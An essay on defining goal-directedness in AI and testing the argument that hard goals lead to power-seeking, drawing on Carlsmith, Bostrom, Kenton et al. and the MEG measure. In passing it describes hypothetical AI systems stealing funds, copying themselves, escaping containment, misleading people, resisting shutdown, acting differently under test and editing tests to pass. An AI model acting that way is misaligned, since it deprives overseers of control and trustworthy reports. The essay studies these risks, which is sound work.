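# Defining goal-directedness in AI systems, and whether hard goals lead to power-seeking

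## The inference from hard goals to power-seeking, and the terms it uses

In AI safety, power-seeking is behaviour that gains or keeps power, such as acquiring money or computing capacity, or making it harder for people to switch a system off. Since about 2008, a number of researchers and philosophers have argued that AI systems may come to behave this way even if nobody designs them to, because power is useful for so many other things. One version of the argument holds that achieving hard goals requires systems whose behaviour centres on reaching them, and that gaining power will often be part of the best plan for such systems.

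Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, use the example of an AI system asked to find a treatment for cancer. Their criterion of success is a medical intervention that can remove all the cancer cells from a patient's body while leaving the other cells intact and the patient otherwise unharmed. The criterion doesn't specify how to achieve this, since nobody yet knows how.

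Suppose the system now has a budget, a share of a computing cluster and a six-month trial. In the fourth month, it has two promising compounds left and no money to test them. A plan that brings in more money is then more likely to lead to a treatment than one that doesn't. The same is true of a plan that secures more computing power, if the system's simulations are waiting behind other people's jobs. And if the institute intends to close the project in month six with the work unfinished, plans in which the system keeps running are more likely to succeed than plans in which it stops. Money, computing power and continued operation were not part of the assigned task, but they become useful because the task is long and the system's resources and time are limited.

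A system that needs money could get it legitimately, as a human team leader would by writing a grant application, but it could also steal it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists other possibilities of that sort: breaking out of a contained environment, making backup copies of itself, misleading people about its goals, and resisting attempts to retrain it or shut it off. He also separates power-seeking from harm in general. Through a flaw in its objectives, a system that runs the electricity grid for two towns might supply only one of them during certain storms. People may suffer badly, but the system is not seeking power. It would be if it hacked into other computers to work out the distribution better, or resisted when its operators tried to take it off the grid.

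### The five claims

Getting from the cancer task to the worry takes five claims.

1. The tasks people most want done are hard. A goal is hard, in this argument, when only a very small share of the available action sequences achieves it and nobody can specify the route in advance.
2. Doing such tasks reliably takes a goal-directed system, that is, one whose behaviour is organised around achieving a goal, so that it reaches the goal across varied conditions.
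3. Such a system will use new methods and draw on a wide range of actions.
4. Among the plans then open to it, the ones that gain power have an advantage over the ones that do not.
5. The system will carry out plans that gain power, and to a harmful degree.

Barnett and Gillen defend something close to claims 1 to 3. Claims 4 and 5 draw on older work about what almost any agent has reason to do.

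One of these claims can be true while another is false. Stealing the money might be the plan most likely to produce a treatment, yet the system might still not steal it. Its training may have given it a constraint, meaning a limit on which actions it may take regardless of the outcome. Or it may lack the capability, meaning it would fail at the theft even with full effort. The words "to a harmful degree" also matter, because a system that requests and receives one more processor has gained a little power, but not enough to be a concern.

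A chain of claims like this is usually much less probable than any single claim in it. Someone who gives each claim an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole chain about 33 per cent. Carlsmith reasons this way about a different argument with six premises, which starts with whether anyone will be able to build the relevant systems by 2070 and ends with existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He put the total at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and at more than 10 per cent in May 2022. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, the philosophers Levinstein and Rushing (2023) give a personal estimate of 25 per cent that an advanced AI system will pursue power in a way that poses an existential threat. These estimates are for different propositions, so comparing them is not very informative. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey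 of the philosophical literature, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) report no consensus. A vocal few think human extinction is the default outcome of advanced AI, while others, including David Thorstad, question whether the risk is significant.

### Goals, policies and environments

A *goal* is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about, or one that the system represents and acts to bring about. The cancer task sets an *outcome goal* because success depends on the resulting state of the world, not on the steps taken. An instruction to run four hundred assays in a given order does not set an outcome goal. Real assignments usually combine an outcome with constraints, such as finding a treatment without any unapproved spending.

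A system pursues *final goals* for their own sake and *instrumental goals* because they help it achieve something else. For example, a system might want laboratory space because it helps with finding a treatment. If it wanted the space only instrumentally, it would stop acquiring more once that no longer helped. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of plane passengers, who all have tickets because they want to go somewhere, not because they like tickets and would buy any on offer. Similarly, a system could persistently pursue money or computing power without containing anything that corresponds to a love of either.

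The *action space* is the set of actions a system can take, including those it can take through the tools, accounts and people it can reach. A language model that can only print text for one researcher has a much smaller action space than the same model with an email address, a login to a computing cluster and a purchasing account. The people who deploy a system therefore determine much of its action space, though perhaps not all of it, since a capable system may find ways to reach more than they intended.

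A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action a system takes in each situation, or the probability of each action. It covers more than an everyday plan because it includes situations that never come up. For example, "Ask the institute for money when the budget runs out, and stop if it refuses" is part of a policy, and the instruction to stop still belongs to the policy even if the institute always pays.

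A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number that measures how good it is, which lets us compare policies by their results. For example, a cure without side effects might score 100, a cure with serious side effects 60, and no cure 0. A policy with a 10 per cent chance of the first cure, and otherwise no cure, has an expected utility of 10. A policy with a 30 per cent chance of the second, and otherwise no cure, has an expected utility of 18, so it ranks higher. Levinstein and Rushing point out that one can represent nearly any behaviour as maximising the expected value of some utility function, so the existence of such a function does not show that a system has a goal in the ordinary sense.

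Mathematical work on power often also models the environment as a *Markov decision process*, which has four parts: states the world can be in, actions, transitions (the probability of moving from one state to another after a given action) and rewards. In the cancer case, a state might record the remaining budget, the compounds tested so far and whether the system is running. Ordering an assay is an action. It leads to a state with less money and either a useful result or no result, and the transitions give the probability of each. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the world got there. Being switched off can also be a state, which the system cannot leave through any action of its own.

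### Instrumental convergence

The idea behind claim 4 predates any system that could plausibly act on it. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume in 2008, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These included protecting themselves, keeping their utility functions unaltered and acquiring resources. In a March 2008 conference talk, published as a transcript titled *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess robot. A robot that values playing chess gives a very low score to any action that lets someone turn it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. By similar reasoning, he expected it to break into other machines, copy itself there and steal resources, unless its designers took great care.

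The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the thesis that most later writers cite, and named it instrumental convergence. According to the thesis, several instrumental values would make an agent more likely to succeed at many different final goals and in many different circumstances, so these values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and acquiring resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge, which an instrumental value doesn't require. For example, filing a tax return serves many human goals, if only by averting trouble, but hardly anyone feels an urge to do it.

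The thesis combines a statement about usefulness, that these things raise the chance of success for many goals, with a prediction about behaviour, that many agents will pursue them. Bostrom joins the two with the word "implying", and much of the later dispute is about whether the first does imply the second, which is roughly the step from claim 4 to claim 5.

Even the claim about usefulness applies only to a wide range of goals, not all of them. Bales and colleagues note that more money does little for the goal of doing nothing. They also discuss an objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argues that future systems will get their particular goals from their training and their makers' intentions, so a statement about the wide space of possible goals might be true but irrelevant to those systems.

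A strategy can be useful for a goal without being the best way to achieve it. A $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco is more useful for getting there than staying at home, but a traveller with other uses for the money would do better to buy a $400 ticket if one is available. Arbital therefore calls a strategy convergent only if, for most goals, no strategy outside its class does better. Let U be a utility function, π a policy, and E[U | π] the expected utility of following π. The best policy for U maximizes E[U | π]. A class of policies X, such as all those that acquire resources, is convergent if the best policy is in X for most choices of U. The entry suggests a threshold of 90 per cent of all workable utility functions that can be written as a short computer program, though it describes the figure as arbitrary.

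The plausibility of the inference then depends heavily on how broadly X is defined. If X is "acquire resources", it is hard to imagine many goals for which the best policy avoids it altogether. But if X is "take over the institute's cluster by force", the AI in the cancer case could instead ask for a larger allocation, which may bring nearly as much computing power at far less risk of ending the project. So the most defensible version of convergence covers a good deal of harmless behaviour, and the harmful version needs an extra argument that the less risky, permitted routes do worse.

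Acquiring resources would sometimes plainly serve a system's goal. Arbital describes a superintelligent system that nobody can oppose and whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would get far more paperclips by converting all reachable matter than by trading with humans. Bostrom doubts that a modest goal would prevent this. A system with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources to keep checking its count, provided it gave up nothing to get them and had no better use for them. He also grants that acquiring resources may often not be worth the effort for agents that have no easy way to do it or that face competitors of similar strength. A medical research system running on somebody else's cluster looks much more like one of these agents.

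### Three senses of power

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "power", which Levinstein and Rushing split into three notions. One of them, *resource control*, is control over things and people that matter to humans. The President of the United States has it, and so does the owner of a national news company. The restriction to what matters to humans is deliberate, so controlling one of Jupiter's moons would not count in the same way as controlling all the iron on Earth, even if the moon were useful for some goal.

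*Goal robustness* is being able to reach one fixed goal whatever happens. If two people are taking the bus to the airport and only one has money for a taxi in case the bus breaks down, that person has more power in this sense, even though the money gives them no control over anyone else. The resources that provide robustness depend on the goal and the agent's abilities. Money does little for someone who wants to become a monk, and a car helps a commuter only if they can drive.

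*Goal-agnostic power* is being in a position to reach many different goals, and it is relative to what an observer knows. If a stranger receives ten million dollars, an observer who doesn't know what he wants can still expect him to get more of it. Carlsmith defines power in almost the same way, as the type of thing that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives in a given environment.

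"Power" in claims 4 and 5 means resource control, the sense that matters to the worry that humans would lose their say over their own future to AI. The arguments for convergence, however, most directly support the other two senses. Any agent with a distant goal has reason to want robustness, almost by definition. Whether robustness requires control over what humans need is a separate question, which Levinstein and Rushing think nobody can answer without knowing the goal and the agent's other means. They observe that the presidency brings enormous resource control but would get in the way of a person who wanted to play professional baseball. If the cancer system lines up a backup supplier of reagents, it makes its goal more robust, but it gains resource control worth worrying about only if it then holds a supply that other laboratories and hospitals cannot do without.

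## Choosing a definition of goal-directedness

Claims 2 to 5 all concern goal-directed systems, but researchers disagree about what makes a system goal-directed. Their definitions fall into four main families. In the first, a goal-directed system reaches the same outcome despite disturbance. In the second, we can use a goal to predict what the system does in new situations. In the third, the system represents outcomes and plans towards them. In the fourth, the system would act differently if its actions had different effects.

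A simpler definition would call a system goal-directed if its behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function. The AI researcher Rohin Shah rejects this definition in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) because nearly any behaviour satisfies it, a problem Levinstein and Rushing also raise. For any system, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly what the system does over its whole lifetime and 0 to every other history. A rock lying on a beach maximises such a function, and so does a robot that only twitches. The function can't be used to predict behaviour, because nobody can write it down until the behaviour is over.

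The usual reply is to allow only some utility functions, such as short ones about the state of the world. Shah wants to count human well-being as a goal, but not choosing actions that begin with the letter A, and he admits he doesn't know how to distinguish the two in theory. The four families are easier to understand as different attempts to make this distinction.

### Reaching the same outcome despite disturbance

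The oldest family of definitions dates from the 1940s, when heat-seeking missiles and automatic regulators led philosophers to ask what such machines had in common with a hunting falcon. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, traces the answer through Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow in 1943, Braithwaite in 1953 and Ernest Nagel in 1961. On this account, a system is goal-directed towards an outcome if and only if its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to that outcome. Behaviour is plastic if the system reaches the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal routes, as a falcon makes for its prey from anywhere in the field. It is persistent if the system compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, that would otherwise stop it, as a falcon changes course when its prey does.

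This condition does not depend on anyone's intentions. Tugby mentions Rosenblueth and Wiener's remark that a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people even if its designer did not intend it to. Similarly, the goal an AI system reliably reaches may differ from the goal its developers meant to give it.

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) gives the most general definition. An *optimizing system* has a small set of target configurations and a larger set of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction. From anywhere in the basin, the system tends to move towards the target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still converges on 1.414. Similarly, if someone removes a few walls overnight, a team of builders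 puts them back up. Moving billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because a nudge to one ball changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it doesn't qualify either, because its target set is no smaller than its starting set and a water molecule placed outside has no tendency to return.

This condition rules out the trivial utility function. The target set must be small compared with the basin and stay the same when the path changes, so one cannot choose whatever happened as the target.

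A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also counts as an optimizing system, and so does a growing tree. Flint accepts this and treats goal-directed agents as a smaller class within optimizing systems. He also describes properties that distinguish these systems. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. *Duality* is how cleanly it divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. *Retargetability* is whether a tiny change would give it a different target. The ball still reaches the bottom if its position or speed changes, but not if a barrier blocks the slope. A robot tasked with getting the ball down could lift it over the barrier, and a small change to the robot's memory could make it push the ball uphill instead. But the robot also adds new ways for the system to fail, since flipping a single bit in its code might disable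 it.

A harder problem for this family is that a system may have a goal it never reaches. A machine that always overshoots its target, for example, may still be aiming at it. Tugby discusses a cat that crouches by a mousehole from which nothing emerges. It catches no mouse, and its crouching would fit other goals equally well. He thinks the best repair for this family is to say what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared. Goal-directedness then depends on what a system would do, which raises a difficulty that the causal definitions share.

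### Predicting behaviour in new situations

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we take the *intentional stance* towards a system, treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them. We have reason to do so when this predicts the system's behaviour better, or with less work, than a description of its physics or design. Shah gives a version for AI, in which a system is goal-directed if, for some goal, we can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out which behaviour would best achieve that goal.

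He illustrates this with two programs that play noughts and crosses. One uses the rules to search ahead through the possible moves and replies, and picks the best move. The other looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically under the normal rules, so nobody could tell them apart from a record of those games, however long. If someone then changes the rules so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, while the second loses to any competent opponent.

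This definition suits the debate about power because the worry is a prediction about how a system will behave in new circumstances, such as when somebody first tries to switch it off. Shah also considers defining goal-directedness by the tendency to acquire power and resources, but decides that this tendency is more a consequence than a defining feature. That seems right. Otherwise goal-directed systems would seek power by definition, and we would have to show that a system seeks power before we could call it goal-directed.

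A laptop does not count as goal-directed under this definition, because the goal has to predict behaviour better than rival descriptions do. A laptop speeds up its fan when it gets warm and dims its screen when the battery runs low, so we could predict a fair amount of its behaviour by supposing that it aims to stay cool and charged. But we could predict the fan and the screen just as well from a page of the laptop's manual. From the same page, we could also predict that the laptop will run a pointless calculation until the battery is flat, which we could not predict from the supposed goal.

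Even so, the best description of a system depends partly on who is predicting. Shah points out that "it is pursuing a goal" may be our best model of a system only because we know so little about how it works. In that case, we should be very unsure what it would do in extreme situations. Describing a system as pursuing a goal supports the argument about power only if the goal lets people, including those who understand how the system works, predict its behavior accurately across many new situations.

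*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) gives a formal definition related to Dennett's approach. It uses partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent can't observe the state directly and has to form beliefs about it. A machine meets the definition if we can consistently interpret its internal states as such beliefs and the machine as solving the resulting decision problem. Even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as acting, though its actions exist only in the interpretation. That may be acceptable in a theory of agency, but it is too permissive for predicting what a system will do to the world.

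Predictive tests can also identify the wrong goal when a system is bad at what it does. The essay *Goal-directedness* describes a wasp that gets caught in a sugar-water trap. The goal of ending up in the trap fits its behaviour better than the goal of collecting sugar. Similarly, a chess program that usually loses looks as if it is trying to lose. The essay proposes including the system's limits and beliefs in the explanation, such as how many positions the program can examine per move. An animal that avoids a nutritious berry, for example, may be unable to tell it from a poisonous one. If a good berry is worth 2 and a poisonous one −100, avoiding both is sensible once about one berry in fifty is poisonous.

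However, we could explain any behaviour by any goal if we invented enough limits and false beliefs for the system. *Goal-directedness* therefore counts these additions towards the complexity of the explanation, so a plain description of the mechanism is a better explanation than a goal that needs many of them.

### Representing outcomes and planning towards them

Definitions in the third family depend on what happens inside a system. To count as goal-directed, the system must represent possible outcomes, consider ways of bringing them about, and choose between those ways by their outcomes. In 2020, Richard Ngo proposed a fuller list of six traits: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) includes his list in its survey of earlier accounts.

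In the cancer case, *self-awareness* would mean that the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the trial. *Planning* means considering many possible sequences of actions, including long ones. *Consequentialism*, used more broadly here than in ethics, means choosing between those plans by the value of their outcomes. *Scale* means taking into account effects that are far away or years ahead. *Coherence* means that all parts of the system pursue the plan it has judged best. *Flexibility* means changing the plan when, for example, a compound turns out to be toxic.

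Each trait comes in degrees, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another. For example, a navigation app that reroutes drivers around traffic is consequentialist to a limited extent, but has little self-awareness. Ngo offered the list as a starting point, not a precise definition. Kenton and colleagues say that the list describes agents in a much stronger sense than their own definition requires, and that each trait leaves room for interpretation.

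A structural definition gives a reason to expect new behaviour, because a system that compares plans by their outcomes can choose a plan nobody has seen before. The drawback is that applying the definition seems to require access to the system's internals. The numbers inside a neural network aren't labelled "plan" or "outcome", and outsiders often can't examine them at all. A language model may write out its reasoning, but the text might not match the computation that produces its actions.

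Experiments from outside can recover some of the structure. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) describes a doctor who treats patients for diseases that the experimenter cannot observe directly. The experimenter changes the disease in the population and can work out, from how the doctor's treatment policy adapts, how common the diseases are and which causes which. The result is exact if the doctor always chooses the best treatment. In simulations, the method still identified the causal structure with high accuracy when the agent sometimes chose worse treatments.

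That is only a partial answer, because it recovers what a system has learned about causes in a very small problem and doesn't show whether the system compares long plans or what it values in them. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, which covers systems from simple dynamical systems to language models, proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish the appearance of a goal from mechanisms that store and stabilise information about one. Some access to a system's internals still seems hard to avoid when testing for planning.

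### Acting differently when actions have different effects

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

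0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, 0.30. Suppose an experimenter now changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and gives the mouse the chance to learn this. A mouse that is after the cheese switches to the left. It also switches if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way.

The method also separates final goals from instrumental ones. A variable is a final goal of a decision when two conditions hold:

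1. The policy still responds to changes in how the variable comes about, even after the experimenter has cut the variable off from everything it affects.
2. The response disappears once the experimenter cuts the decision off from everything it affects.

The mouse stops responding to changes in the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, so its position was only instrumental. We could test the cancer system in the same way, by making money useless for the research and ensuring the system knows this. If it then stops trying to raise money, it wanted the money for the research. If it continues, it may have come to value money for its own sake, or it may just be acting out of habit.

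Kenton and colleagues also apply the test to a recommender system. One of them, Tom Everitt, had earlier co-written a paper proposing that developers train such a system on clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if engineers build that model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predicted clicks and so the system's policy. Since the system adapts to the way its recommendations influence people, Kenton and colleagues conclude that it influences them in a goal-directed way.

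Whether something counts as an agent depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A thermostat isn't an agent by itself, because it wouldn't adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the finished policy generally doesn't, because training has ended.

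Their proof that the method finds the right agents and goals relies on strong assumptions, such as that agents always choose the best policy and that experimenters can set every mechanism in the environment as they like. When these assumptions don't hold, the method can find agents where there are none.

Tugby's objection to counterfactual definitions applies both here and to the repaired version of the first family. He compares goal-directedness with dispositions such as fragility, which philosophers once hoped to define by what an object would do in certain circumstances. For example, a wire might be defined as live if and only if current would flow when a conductor touched it. This definition fails if a device would cut the power at the instant of contact, because the wire is live but no current would flow. Philosophers call such a device a *fink*. Similarly, the cat might be waiting for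 a mouse but forget it if its owner offered it salmon the moment the mouse appeared.

The philosopher David Lewis tried to repair the definition by requiring the object to keep the relevant internal properties for long enough to respond. That deals with the fink, but not with an *antidote*, which blocks the response from outside. For example, boron rods stop a chain reaction in a pile of uranium without changing the uranium's disposition to produce one. The repair also fails for *mimickers*, which produce the response in an object that lacks the disposition. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would break when struck if someone nearby hated the noise enough to tear it apart. One could add the condition that no obstacles are present, but the list of obstacles might never end. If "obstacle" just means anything that prevents the outcome, the condition becomes empty.

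Such cases are plausible for AI. A monitor that cuts an agent's network access whenever the agent tries to copy itself acts as an antidote, because it blocks attempts that would otherwise succeed. An agent that recognises a test and behaves differently is closer to the fink case. If an operator restarts a program every time it crashes, the program persists without doing anything to keep itself running.

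Tugby explores the reply that goal-directedness is a real property of a system, which explains what the system would do but is distinct from it. On this view, someone judging an AI system can treat counterfactual tests as evidence of goal-directedness and not as its definition, so one failed trial need not be decisive. It makes sense to vary the conditions, remove the monitor in an isolated copy, and measure how often the response occurs. Tugby mentions a proposal of this kind by Manley and Wasserman, who require a disposition to show itself in a suitable proportion of cases. He considers it one of the more promising recent proposals, though he thinks it has problems.

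### Four systems under the four definitions

The definitions differ most clearly on simple or rigid systems. Four systems to compare are a thermostat, a digger wasp, a chess program and a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands to complete a programming task).

The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to inspect the burrow. In the well-known story, if an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres while the wasp is inside, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. It can repeat this dozens of times without taking the cricket straight in.

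| System | Robustness | Prediction | Internal structure | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, for a range of temperatures | No: "turns on below 20 degrees" predicts at least as well | No | Not by itself, but yes with its design process |
| Digger wasp | Weakly: it recovers from one displacement, but repeated ones hold it up indefinitely | No: the routine predicts better | No sign of planning | Not for this routine, but arguably yes with natural selection |
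| Chess program | Yes on the board, if it plays well | Yes in new positions; under new rules, only if it can use them | Partly: it may search ahead, but only over chess positions | Yes if it searches using the current rules; generally no if it is a fixed policy |
| Coding agent | Often, but the range needs testing | Often, though more than one goal may fit | Partly, and hard to settle from outside | Often, if it can learn what has changed |

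Whether a chess program counts as goal-directed depends on how it works. A program that searches using whatever rules it is given resembles Shah's first noughts-and-crosses player, while one that has learned good moves for standard chess may play very badly when the rules change.

The coding agent is a less obvious case because its network normally stays fixed after training, and other finished policies fail the causal test. But Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because it is easy to tell a human, in ordinary language, that an action now has different consequences, and one can tell a coding agent the same way. If the agent learns that a command which used to copy files now deletes them, and it uses another command to finish the task, it has adapted to the change without further training.

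It is harder to say which goal an agent has. "Make the tests pass" and "write code that does what the user asked" predict the same behaviour for most tasks. They predict different behaviour when the agent could pass by editing the tests, so we can use those cases to find out which goal predicts better. An agent might also edit the tests in some projects and write the code the user asked for in others, in which case neither goal predicts its behaviour very well.

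### Clean and messy goal-directedness

People debating AI alignment often assume that a system's goals are separate from its abilities. In his later report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith describes this as a "goal slot" attached to a "goal-pursuing engine", which contains the system's model of the world, its ability to reason about means and ends, and its other skills. Changing the goal in the slot would make the same engine pursue something else. He calls this *clean* goal-directedness. *Messy* goal-directedness comes instead from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations trigger, with no clear line between the system's goals and its beliefs or skills.

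Messy systems tend to be more like the wasp. Carlsmith uses the term "sphex-ish", from the wasp's Latin name, for apparent goal-pursuit that comes from heuristics and breaks down when the inputs change a little. He thinks humans are somewhere in the middle. We can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but we also take a cookie because we walked past the jar. Explicit reasoning isn't always better. A bond trader with good instincts may outperform one who reasons through every trade, even though the same instincts would fail in cryptocurrency. Training across varied environments favours explicit reasoning, while pressure to be fast in a narrow range of environments favours heuristics.

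This affects what we can predict from a goal. Carlsmith compares two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. One cares about animals and wants the job so he can donate his wages to animal charities, and the other loves the work. The first would probably do the job worse however hard he tried, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals. If an AI's values and skills mix in this way, giving it a new goal won't automatically direct all of its abilities at that goal.

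A messy system isn't necessarily safe. Humans are fairly messy, and many seek power. But when a messy system pursues a goal in one setting, that is weaker evidence that it would pursue the goal competently everywhere. Carlsmith's example is AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. It adapts to some variety in its games in ways that reliably help it win, but it is brittle in other ways, and it would need to be substantially more goal-directed to play well as part of a long-term plan to gain power after training.

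Goal-directedness comes in degrees under each definition, but for different reasons. Under Flint's, systems differ in the kinds and sizes of disturbance they can withstand. Under the others, a goal can predict behaviour in more or fewer new situations, a system can have each of Ngo's traits to a different degree, and a policy may adapt to some changes in its effects but not others. These scales can disagree, so there may be no single answer to which of two systems is more goal-directed. A good thermostat probably holds a temperature more reliably than a coding agent completes difficult projects, but the agent can deal with many more kinds of obstacle.

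### Which definition each claim needs

Claim 2, that doing hard tasks reliably takes a goal-directed system, fits the robustness definition best. Reliability means reaching the outcome across varied conditions, so the claim is almost true by definition, provided the conditions vary enough. The claim is much stronger under the structural definition, where it means that no collection of heuristics or separate narrow programs could do the same work without something that represents the final outcome and plans towards it.

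Claim 3, about new methods and a wide range of actions, requires the predictive definition, applied to situations where the system's familiar methods fail. If we predict from the goal that the system will find another way, and it does, that is direct evidence for the claim. Robustness is not enough, because a system might handle many known disturbances with stored responses and never invent a method. Evidence of planning would also help, since planning would explain where the new methods come from.

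Claim 4 compares plans, so it needs a goal clear enough to rank them by. A target set in Flint's sense, together with a description of the environment and the available actions, is enough. The claim can be true whether or not any system makes the comparison. For example, a plan that raises money may give the best chance of a cancer treatment even if the system in charge never considers it.

Claim 5, at least in its usual form, requires the strongest sense of goal-directedness. For a system to seek power because power would help, its behaviour has to depend on what power would do for its goal. This is the causal definition, applied to the deployed system and to actions such as raising money or avoiding shutdown. For situations unlike any in training, the claim usually also assumes that the system plans. Carlsmith says that talk of convergent instrumental goals requires attributing goals to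 AI systems in a sense that allows them to reason strategically about how to reach those goals. He adds that confusions about goal-directedness are among his top candidates for how the whole alignment debate might be misguided. A system could also seek power out of habit or for its own sake, but that would need a different argument from the one about usefulness.

An argument goes wrong when it establishes one kind of goal-directedness and then relies on another. Suppose a coding agent completes 95 per cent of its tasks across a thousand varied projects. This is good evidence of robustness, but it doesn't show that the agent compares long-term plans and so would notice that a second purchasing account would help. That conclusion relies on the structural definition, which needs separate evidence, because even a system that makes no plans, such as a thermostat, can be very reliable.

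A language model with no separate goal slot could still reach the same outcome despite a wide range of obstacles, possibly by gaining access that nobody meant it to have. The lack of a slot shows only that the model's goal-directedness isn't clean. Sceptics would make the same mistake in reverse if they concluded from it that the model won't pursue any outcome persistently.

An argument can also switch, less visibly, from one system to another. Training can adapt a model towards whatever earns reward, so the training process may be goal-directed by the causal test while the finished model is not. Claim 5 is about the deployed model. Evidence that training in a different environment would have produced a different model doesn't show that the deployed model will change its behaviour in response to information that money, computing power or continued operation would help.

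## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

If goal-directedness comes in degrees, it would help to measure it. The most developed attempt is *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which builds on Dennett's intentional stance. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better we predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

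### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Their example is again a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, this time without ice. The cheese is equally likely to be in the left or right square, and the mouse can see which. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. How goal-directed is it towards getting cheese?

The first step is to model the situation causally by listing the variables and which ones affect which others. The position of the cheese affects the mouse's move, and the position and the move together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. The second step is to pick a decision, here the move, and a candidate utility function, which gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The utility function is a hypothesis about the mouse, and the rest of the calculation tests how well it predicts the move.

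A mouse can be goal-directed without being perfect at getting what it wants. The third step therefore finds the most random policy for each average utility that some policy could achieve, from the worst to the best. "Random" here means high in entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable a choice is. For example, a mouse could get the cheese 80 per cent of the time by always succeeding when the cheese is on the right and succeeding 60 per cent of the time when it is on the left. But wanting cheese doesn't explain why the mouse would do better on the right. The most random policy with the same success rate goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time on both sides, so it depends only on the mouse's goal and level of success.

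The last step is to find which of these policies best predicts what the system does, and to subtract how well chance predicts it:

MEG(π, U) = max over q in M(U) of E[ Σ ( log q(D | Pa(D)) − log(1/n(D)) ) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the system's actual policy, and U is the candidate utility function.
- M(U) is the set of most random policies from the third step, and q is any one of them.
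- D is a decision, and Σ adds up the terms for all the decisions in the task.
- Pa(D) is what directly affects the decision, such as the position of the cheese that the mouse sees. The name is short for "parents", after the arrows in a causal diagram.
- q(D | Pa(D)) is the probability that q gives to the action the system took in that situation.
- n(D) is the number of available actions, so 1/n(D) is the probability that a random guess gives to each.
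- E is the average over the situations and actions that come up when the system follows π.
- log is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of a probability is zero for a certain and correct prediction, and more negative the less probable the prediction made the action.

For the 80 per cent mouse, the best predictor is the policy that also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Its average log probability is

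0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

A random guess between two moves has a log probability of log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the best predictor is always right and has a log probability of 0, so MEG is 0.69. If the mouse moves at random, no policy in the set predicts it better than chance, and MEG is 0.

In a Markov decision process, the policies in M(U) all have the same form, so they don't have to be checked one at a time. The probability of an action rises exponentially with its expected utility, at a rate set by a single number, the rationality parameter β. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. The 80 per cent mouse has a β of about 0.69. In tasks with many steps, the algorithm works backwards from the last decision, then adjusts β until the model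 policy's average utility matches the system's.

For a known goal in a fixed environment, MEG therefore depends only on the system's average utility. The mouse that always succeeds on the right and succeeds 60 per cent of the time on the left also scores 0.19, although its pattern of mistakes is different.

### What the score can and cannot show

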